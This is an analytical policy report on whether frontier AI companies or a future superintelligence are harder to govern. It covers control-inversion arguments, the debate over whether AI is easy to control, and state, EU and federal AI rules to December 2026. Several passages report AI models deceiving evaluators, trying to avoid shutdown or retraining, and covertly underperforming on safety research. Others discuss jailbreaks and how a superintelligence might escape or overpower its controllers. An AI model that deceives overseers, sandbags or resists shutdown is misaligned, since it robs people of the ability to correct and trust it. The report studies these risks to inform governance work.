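# Regulating AI companies now or governing superintelligence later: which is harder, and how to choose policy fights

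## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI governance is the set of laws, contracts, standards and habits people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. People who work on it disagree about where to begin. Many want rules for the companies that train today's most capable models. Others worry more about superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, and they want governments to be ready before one does.

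Few organisations can afford to work well on both regulating AI companies now and governing superintelligence later. A foundation with money for one more project this year could pay lawyers and lobbyists to persuade a state legislature to make AI companies report incidents, or it could pay a team to work out what information and legal powers a government would need if a superintelligence were a year away. The choice depends partly on whether companies are easier to constrain than a superintelligence would be, and partly on whether a small rule now does more good than a large one later.

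Regulating AI companies and preparing to govern superintelligence both happen in the present, even though people describe the choice as "now or later". Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. A government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. Some work also serves both projects, since a government office staffed with good AI engineers could check a company's safety claims this year and would be just as useful for governing superintelligence later.

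### What a rule would bind

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In this report, regulation means binding rules on firms. Governance means any arrangement that steers conduct, including regulation but also voluntary pledges and industry standards.

The distinction matters because there is a lot of AI governance but, outside a few jurisdictions with AI laws, not much AI regulation. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, and calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding". He adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. Counting published principles is therefore a poor way to judge how constrained a developer is.

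Excellence at one task does not meet the definition of superintelligence. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made it about 52 times faster. That is superhuman work, but on a narrow problem whose goal people had set. The company also reported that Claude was still far behind skilled humans at choosing which goals to pursue.

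### Three stages

This report divides the development of superintelligence into three stages because a government would face a different situation in each. In the human-built stage, people in companies design and train the models, with AI as one of their tools. In the automated-research stage, AI systems do most of the research and engineering for the next model, though people still own the company and set its aims. The superintelligence stage begins once a superintelligence exists.

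AI progress could stop before superintelligence. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, as possible but not inevitable. It also thinks progress could stall, perhaps for lack of chips or electricity, but considers this unlikely.

As of December 2026, the leading companies are between the human-built stage and the automated-research stage. The evidence people cite most often is the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher who had stopped writing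 code altogether.

These percentages make automation look further along than it is, partly because research involves more than writing code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed, and that the share changes depending on whether one counts throwaway scripts.

A better measure is who runs the work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, has a scale for this. At the level called "AI leads", humans give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work, according to Yang's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn. By that standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. It collaborated on more than 90% and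 worked fully autonomously on none. If the automated-research stage begins when AI leads most of the work, Anthropic had not reached it in August. It could get there soon at the pace of those five months, but five months of one company's figures is weak evidence for a date.

METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed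 with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a small picture of what the automated-research stage might be like. A group of Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

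### Words for comparing policy efforts

Tractability is how much a given amount of effort can be expected to change an outcome after opponents have responded. For example, a shopkeeper who cuts prices gains few customers if the shop across the road then cuts its prices too. Opponents' responses matter a good deal in AI policy because the companies affected by a proposal can outspend most of its supporters.

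Leverage is the means a government has to make a developer comply, such as courts, contracts, chip supply and licences. Chesterman notes that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms. But a handful of private companies decide what to build and when to release it. A government with plenty of leverage can still lack the expertise to know when to use it.

The window is the period in which governments could still impose effective constraints on AI if they chose to. Similarly, neighbours can object to a new house while the planning application is open, but they have little to gain by objecting after a family has moved in. Nobody knows when the window for AI will close, or whether it will close all at once.

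Path dependence means that early decisions make some later decisions easier and others harder. A couple who buy a house miles from the nearest station will end up buying a second car. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. A decent first law may give later lawmakers something to build on, but a clumsy one may obstruct them for decades.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A traveller who is unsure of the date pays extra for a refundable ticket. Similarly, a government that wants to be able to act on AI at short notice has to pay for a regulator with the staff and legal powers to do so. Option value can therefore be a reason to act now, though people often take it as a reason to do nothing yet.

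### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology. Collingridge observed that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

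His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 anyone could have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but changing course is hard because so much else depends on the car. Governments have acted both too early and too late. Chesterman cites the US moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind, and the struggle to deal with social media after two decades of inaction.

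To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling explain that, in his view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers and enormous data centres, looks a lot like the arrangement he warned about.

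Croy found a weakness in this advice. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and in its early days nobody can say how much is worth spending. Someone who could not predict air pollution in 1908 could not have judged how much to spend on a system for monitoring it. Croy answers that prediction improves by degrees, so the choice is not between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. A forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about those of petrol cars.

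AI in 2026 is also somewhere in the middle. Its developers publish measurements of how fast they are automating their own work, and outsiders have begun to check them, so our ignorance is far from complete. Cars took decades to become hard to change, but if AI research really has doubled its pace at one leading company within a year, the time between knowing too little and acting too late may be short. Collingridge also described late control as mostly expensive and slow, and only sometimes impossible, whereas late control of a superintelligence may be more likely to be impossible.

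### Four meanings of "harder"

People who say that companies are harder to control than a superintelligence, or the reverse, can mean at least four things by "harder."

"Harder" can refer to enactment, or getting a rule adopted, where the obstacles are political. Winter and Bullock think an international treaty against frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, while California and New York have already passed transparency laws.

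"Harder" can refer to enforcement, which means detecting violations and compelling compliance. An enforcer needs information as well as penalties, and information about AI development is hard to get even with a company's cooperation. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it unusual access, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

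The next idea is compliance, which here means making the governed thing able to follow the rules. Any company can publish a document by a certain date, but a company ordered to guarantee that its model will never deceive anyone may have no way to do it, however willing its staff and however large the fine. For a superintelligence, compliance depends on the technical question of whether its builders can make a system that follows rules at all.

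Finally, "harder" can refer to recovering from a failure. The rule itself may fail. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to get ahead of home taping, but personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. The country survived that without much trouble. Recovering from a failure of the technology could be far more difficult, particularly if the failed system is more capable than the people trying to correct it.

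The first three difficulties multiply, so for the foundation with one project to fund, the value of working on one depends on the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule has a 50% chance of enactment, that enforcement would then work half the time, and that firms would be able to comply in 90% of those cases. The chance that the rule does its job is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 22.5%. A campaign that raises the chance of enactment to 60% adds 4.5 percentage points. If whatever is being governed had only a 10% chance of being able to comply, the same campaign would add half a point, and the money would probably do more good in technical research. Recovery affects the calculation differently, by determining how much is lost when the rule does not work.

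A proposal can be easy to pass into law but very hard to comply with, or the reverse. A legislature might easily pass a law requiring every future superintelligence to obey a shutdown order, since no company yet has a product the law would affect, but developers might not be able to build a superintelligence that obeys. Companies may spend years fighting a bill that requires them to report incidents, although complying with it would take little more than a few staff and a form.

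## Whether a company or a superintelligence is harder to govern

People who want to regulate companies first often say that companies are easier to govern than a superintelligence. Others reply that companies lobby and sue, which a computer program doesn't do. Both can be right, because a company has offices that inspectors can visit, which makes a law easier to enforce, but it can also lobby to stop the law from passing.

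### Why companies might be easier

The argument that companies are easier to govern is that they depend on people and property that a government can reach, while a superintelligence might not depend on either and could out-plan anyone who tried to restrain it.

The premise about companies is largely true. Only a handful of them train frontier models, and each has offices, bank accounts and staff whom a court can order to testify. Each also needs huge numbers of specialised chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch those chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, as Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*. A developer that defied a court could lose its money, staff or chips.

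Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) also defends the premise about superintelligence in detail. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper lists five requirements for "meaningful human control". Governments already have a rough equivalent of each for companies.

| Requirement | What people must be able to do with a superintelligence | Nearest tool against a company |
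|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what it is doing and why | Audits, subpoenas, testimony from staff |
| Goal modification | Change what it is trying to achieve | Taxes and liability that change what is profitable |
| Behavioural boundaries | Set limits that it will not cross | Civil and criminal law |
| Decision override | Reverse a particular decision | A court injunction |
| Emergency shutdown | Stop it at once | Seizing equipment or cutting off the electricity |

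The tools governments use against companies work slowly, and a company with good lawyers can weaken most of them. Still, a government determined to close a company can usually do it.

Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not meet these requirements for a superintelligence. One is that control is adversarial. A system with almost any goal does better if nobody can switch it off or change the goal, so its overseers would be trying to outwit something faster and more strategic than they are. According to *Keep the Future Human*, evaluators have already seen current models deceive them and try to avoid shutdown or retraining in some circumstances.

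Another reason is that control would fail even if the superintelligence meant well. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of everyone else in the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours, or more than two weeks, pass at the office. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, writes that well-meaning staff would find ways to bypass the chief executive so that the company could get on with its work. A regulator would be in much the same position. If an agency took a week to answer a question, almost a year would pass inside the company.

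Aguirre's remaining reason is the setting in which companies develop AI. Developers race each other, businesses save money by handing more decisions to AI, and systems may spread beyond anyone's control.

This last reason is about people. Companies race and delegate, and governments could in principle stop them from doing so. Part of Aguirre's case that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable is therefore that its builders are hard to restrain. Anyone who cites *Control Inversion* to show that companies are the easy target has to address this part of the argument.

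I also think the slow chief executive proves less than it seems to.

 

Aguirre supports the analogy with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as there are different disturbances. If a system can go wrong in 100 ways that each need their own remedy, and the controller has ten remedies, at least ten different outcomes remain possible however well the controller chooses. Aguirre concludes that a person could control a superintelligence about as well as a fern could control General Motors.

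But the law applies only to the differences that the controller cares about. A tax inspector can check whether General Motors paid its taxes without understanding how it designs gearboxes. Similarly, someone who only wanted to keep a superintelligence within a certain number of chips would need very few responses. The superintelligence might find a way around any simple limit, though, so Aguirre's case depends mostly on the claim that control is adversarial.

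He does see one way developers might be able to control a superintelligence. They would have to use formally verified systems, meaning software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and increase the AI's abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

The argument is strongest on recovery, one of the four meanings of "harder". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often means detecting and correcting them. Governments rely heavily on oversight of companies. If a factory pollutes a river, for example, a court makes the owner pay for the clean-up. That approach fails if nobody is left who can impose a penalty.

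The argument is weaker on enforcement, because inspectors who know where a company is may still have no right to enter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it would inspect.

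The terms of METR's earlier work support the point about authority. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill. A legislature could give AI inspectors powers like a bank supervisor's, so this weakness comes from current law and is easier to fix than anything on Aguirre's list.

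### Why companies might be harder

One reason to think companies are harder to govern is that they resist regulation by lobbying, suing, funding election campaigns and threatening to move. In November 2025, AI companies were pressing Congress to override state AI laws, months after the Senate had rejected a similar measure 99 to 1, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

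Today's AI systems do none of this. A developer can copy a model, test the copies in thousands of invented situations, restore an earlier version and retrain it. If that remains true as models become more capable, a superintelligence could be easier to govern than the company that owns it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a well-known case for optimism in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to a critical reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*.

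Belrose and Pope begin their case with training. A developer can directly adjust the numbers inside a neural network in whatever direction improves its performance, which they call white-box access. A parent can praise or scold a child but cannot adjust the child's brain this way. Developers also control what the system sees and, unlike psychologists studying people, can reset its memory after each experiment so that it has no chance to adapt.

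Belrose and Pope expect these advantages to last even for superhuman AI. They argue that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next", and that the process could continue indefinitely.

Even if Belrose and Pope are right, their argument does not show that companies are harder to govern than AI. They compare AI systems with human beings, and in their examples the developer controls the AI. A regulator cannot retrain Anthropic's model and has to make Anthropic do it, which still requires governing the company.

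Belrose and Pope's discussion of jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get a model past its restrictions, has the same limitation. They argue that jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling AI. That is true for the user, but for a regulator who wanted the restriction to hold, a jailbreak is a failure of enforcement.

Their critics mostly doubted that evidence from weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. Byrnes argues that much of the essay applies only to systems trained like today's language models. A future AI might keep learning as it works, as a company's founder does, and gradually drift away from the version its developers tested. Belrose replied that developers could include this kind of learning in their tests. She also thinks the essay's argument covers any system whose internals developers can adjust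 directly.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another critical reply, compares a theory of how to control a superintelligence to Newtonian mechanics, which many experiments had confirmed but which still failed at high energies. Physicists could then revise Newtonian mechanics. A theory of control would get its real test only when a system had a genuine chance to overpower people, and if it failed then, there might be nobody left to revise it. Pope answered that the critic had misread the essay. In his view, human values are easy for a network to learn, so an AI would acquire them before it could destroy civilisation.

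The claim that each generation can control the next is the weakest part of the case. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that whether the claim holds depends on the kind of control. The process might continue for a long time if each generation can ensure that its successor has the right aims. But if it can only help people guard a successor whose aims may be bad, that safeguard could fail once the successor's work becomes too hard for anyone to check.

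Even the more hopeful version is sensitive to small chances of failure. To use invented numbers, if each handover from one generation to the next succeeds 99% of the time, ten in a row will succeed about 90% of the time. If each succeeds 95% of the time, that falls to about 60%.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle the dispute. In an October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against its intentions was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

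Belrose and Pope could fairly answer that OpenAI found the problem by studying its model, which is the advantage they describe. But white-box access has not enabled either company to guarantee how its models behave. For now, the argument is convincing about passing rules, which companies, unlike models, resist, but unproven about compliance.

Byrnes adds that even an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some developers might not use it. Making them use it would mean passing laws and enforcing them against companies.

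### Whether failure with companies predicts failure with superintelligence

A more pessimistic argument is that a government unable to make a few companies report accidents has no hope of governing something smarter than everyone in the government. The conclusion follows only if the two tasks are hard for the same reasons.

A government's failure to regulate an industry does not prove that it cannot restrain a more powerful adversary. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009.

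How hard it is for a government to restrain something depends only partly on how powerful that thing is. The tobacco companies stood to lose money from regulation, and they had many allies in Congress. Both governments had come to see that they could not win a nuclear war, and Aguirre says this made arms reduction possible.

A government that fails to regulate AI companies might still be able to govern a superintelligence, because the two can be hard to govern for different reasons, technical as well as political. A town whose drivers ignore the speed limit may have no trouble with a driverless bus, because engineers set the bus's top speed. If Belrose and Pope are right, engineers might be able to set a superintelligence's behavior in a similar way. But a government that regulates AI companies well might still be unable to control a superintelligence that escapes from one.

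Failure to regulate AI companies is evidence that superintelligence will be hard to govern, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the effort failed. If a bill on incident reporting fails because legislators rely on AI companies for campaign money, a bill on superintelligence will probably meet the same obstacle. If it fails because few voters care about incident reports, a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities could make voters care more about governing superintelligence. A shortage of government engineers would hurt both efforts. A foundation deciding what to fund next would learn more from finding out why the last bill failed than from counting failed bills.

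### Corporations as superhuman agents

Some people think companies and superintelligence pose the same difficulties for governments because corporations are already superhuman agents. A large company has more knowledge than any of its employees, can outlive its founders and may pursue aims that harm everyone else. On this view, company law has given governments centuries of practice for governing superintelligence.

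Comparing a superintelligence to a company is useful for thinking about motives. Aguirre points out that companies pursuing profit often seek political power to weaken regulation, become secretive to avoid outside control, and undermine research showing that their products are harmful. This can happen without anyone intending to do evil. He expects powerful AI systems to develop similar habits for similar reasons.

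The comparison with a company is less useful for thinking about capabilities. A company can only work as fast as its staff can read, write and hold meetings. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future AI system running as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. A company has to recruit and train people to double its workforce, while the owner of an AI system needs only more chips.

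A company also consists of people, which regulators routinely use to their advantage. Employees can refuse an order, resign, talk to a journalist or testify. They have families and can go to prison. Millions of copies of one model might all make the same choice, so an inspector could not count on one of them to refuse or come forward.

A government is also a superhuman agent in the same sense as a corporation, and often a much larger one. When it regulates a company, both sides are big human organisations, so we can learn little from the history of company law about what happens when one side thinks 50 times faster than the other.

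The distinction between a company and an AI system may also blur before superintelligence arrives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below that level. In the automated-research stage, regulators would be dealing with a company whose AI systems did most of the work. Suppose a developer once needed 1,000 researchers and now needs 50. Regulators could still find the company, but 950 fewer people might notice something wrong and report it. That would make the company harder to govern even if its owners and the law stayed the same.

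### Why the builders come first

Until a superintelligence exists, only people and organisations can follow rules about it. Once it exists, its behaviour will depend heavily on how its builders made it. Governing superintelligence therefore includes governing its builders, who must be the first to carry out any rule about it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the problem similarly in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, explains that a sponsor has to get a developer to do what the sponsor wants, and the developer has to get the AI to do what the developer wants. People have long faced the sponsor's problem, for example when hiring a builder, but the developer's problem is new. Watching how the AI behaves does not reliably solve it, because a system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

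To get a safe superintelligence, a government must get developers to follow its rules, and the developers must then succeed in building a system that behaves as those rules require. The overall chance of success is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. If developers had only a 10% chance of building such a system, even perfect compliance with the government could not raise the overall chance above 10%. Regulating developers is necessary, but additional money may do more good elsewhere.

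That ceiling applies to rules about how a superintelligence must behave, but not to a rule against building one, which works if the developers obey it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No superintelligence would need to comply with that plan, so nearly all the difficulty would be in enacting and enforcing it among companies and governments.

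The argument that builders come first has two limits. First, a government can sometimes act through others, such as chip suppliers, or build the system itself. Second, many rules on AI companies have little to do with superintelligence. A law on how chatbots may advertise could keep a regulator busy for years without teaching it anything about training runs. A law giving inspectors access to those runs would be much more useful.

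### Who controls an obedient superintelligence

If developers fully solve the technical problem, a superintelligence will do whatever its owner asks. Compliance is then easy, because the owner can order the system to follow any rule. But someone still has to govern the owner, who can use the system to lobby, litigate and plan better than anyone else. Passing and enforcing rules could both become harder than they are today.

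Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escaped control. Superintelligence would also make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, and so overlook what people could do with an AI they controlled.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving AI systems duties like those of a professional adviser. They would have to be loyal to human interests, be open about their actions and obtain consent for important decisions. Much depends on whose interests and consent count, because a lawyer who is perfectly loyal to a client may badly harm other people.

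The owner might also have less control than it seemed to. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have still lost it. An owner who approved thousands of recommendations a day without understanding them would be in that position, so governing the owner would do little to govern the system.

Still, the owner of an obedient superintelligence would be a person or organisation with something to lose. A government that had already decided who may give such a system orders, and could check, would be in a far better position than one that began negotiating once the system existed. This is a good reason to regulate companies before they have a superintelligence, even for people who expect AI to be easy to control.

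### Whether governments will decide the endgame

Some people think this focuses too much on companies, because they expect governments to decide how the race to superintelligence ends. A company that built a superintelligence safely would still have to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one a few months later. That would require power over every government on Earth, and governments with armies are unlikely to allow it.

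Aguirre's analysis of the race supports the same conclusion. If one country seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would see a threat, because an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone and a controlled one would endanger its owner's enemies. Nuclear-armed states would have strong reasons to seize or destroy the project. He also thinks that national governments would have to step in to end a race between companies peacefully.

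The claim is plausible about what governments could do, but it is much less certain that they would act in time. They would have to notice that a project was close to superintelligence, understand what that meant and agree on a response. Much of the expertise they would need is in the companies. Clark, who works at Anthropic, noted in November 2025 that Facebook had published software for training models on more than 100,000 AI chips at once, while the largest US government training run he had found used a few thousand.

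Government power could also quickly become ineffective. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a party with a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice. A state might keep its courts and army but be unable to use them effectively against a company with an obedient superintelligence, or against a superintelligence that obeyed nobody.

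If governments do decide how the final stage of AI development goes, persuading companies to make voluntary promises matters less than many campaigners think. Officials' ability to recognise a dangerous project and their authority to stop it matter more. Regulating companies now would give officials some of the experience they need, but they would also need things that ordinary company regulation does not provide, such as plans for dealing with a rival state's project.

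## How hard AI companies have been to regulate so far

The record of regulating AI companies so far is short, but it is the best available evidence of how hard it will be to constrain the builders of a superintelligence. By December 2026, three US states and the European Union had laws aimed at frontier developers. Congress had passed none, partly because its members disagreed about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

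Most of these laws impose modest rules, meaning duties that add little cost, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident. Legislators have had much less success with strong rules, which can stop or delay the development or release of a model. But in June 2026 the US government took a leading model off the market in a day without using any AI law, an action that a count of statutes would not include.

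### California's two bills

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and let the attorney general sue for damages if a model caused a catastrophe or materially helped someone else cause one.

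OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Critics argued that computing power was a poor measure of danger. The bill's shutdown duty applied only to models a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This weakened the critics' other objection, that the duty would discourage developers from releasing open models because nobody can switch off downloaded copies.

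Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not distinguish between models making critical decisions and models doing something trivial. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

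Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. The state senate had passed it by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic endorsed it, while industry associations opposed it. The law took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

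| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, and follow it | Publish one, and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn the model off | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | No duty |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Suppliers of computing power | Covered | Not covered |
| Grounds for a lawsuit by the state | Catastrophic harm, among others | Breaking a duty to publish, report or follow the plan |

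Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on large models, but that does not fully explain why it failed and SB 53 passed. SB 53 has the same focus. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had also asked for better evidence, and an expert working group supplied a report between the two bills. Still, the biggest difference between the bills is what they required companies to do.

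That difference may be smaller than it looks in the table. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued at the time that SB 1047 mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 requires that too, but California gave up the power to hold a developer responsible for the result.

A California State Assembly analysis lists further cuts that legislators made to SB 53 in the bill's last weeks. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers now have to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, so the state may not hear about near misses.

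Another of the cuts could matter more for superintelligence. Developers do not have to publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally, and instead give the state confidential summaries. In the automated-research stage, a company's most important model might be one that no customer has used, and the public would learn little about it from SB 53.

The law costs a large developer very little. The developer needs some staff to write the documents and answer the state's questions. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them in court, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day as a public company in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The maximum fine for one violation would be less than a millionth of that value.

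Penalties for several violations of SB 53 would add up, and no company wants the state to accuse it in court of lying about safety. The law also lets the state punish a developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes its promises legally binding. But the developer writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

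New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a first violation could have cost $10 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version before signing. In both states, the legislature passed a strong bill that the governor was unwilling to sign.

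Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither law gives a regulator power to halt a release or tells a developer what safeguards it must have. An official who read an alarming risk report could ask questions and perhaps alert the newspapers, but could not use either law to keep the model off the market.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit will cost more than publishing a document, because auditors will need time with the developer's staff and records, but the expense is still small for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

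An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The legislature dropped the requirement. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have, so a proposal's defeat in one state is weak evidence that it cannot pass elsewhere.

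The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties. Providers of general-purpose models must document what their models can do and reduce any "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Those that don't can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California.

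A large fine is a weaker deterrent when it is unclear what would trigger it. Just Security notes that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The company largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. The EU could not begin enforcing these duties until August 2026, so there is almost no record yet of how it will use its powers.

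Separate parts of the Act impose duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Most of these duties were meant to start in August 2026. In 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year delay. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

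Lobbying probably explains part of the delay, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. Companies can keep trying to weaken a law after it passes, but they risk new rules being added in the process.

### The voluntary accord

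The US federal government has asked frontier developers for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and create a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

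The companies had little reason to oppose the voluntary accord on AI standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the companies' leaders had drafted its list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and the companies were already taking some of the steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means no court will enforce it. The opposition came from outside the industry. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the companies' race would reduce the risks.

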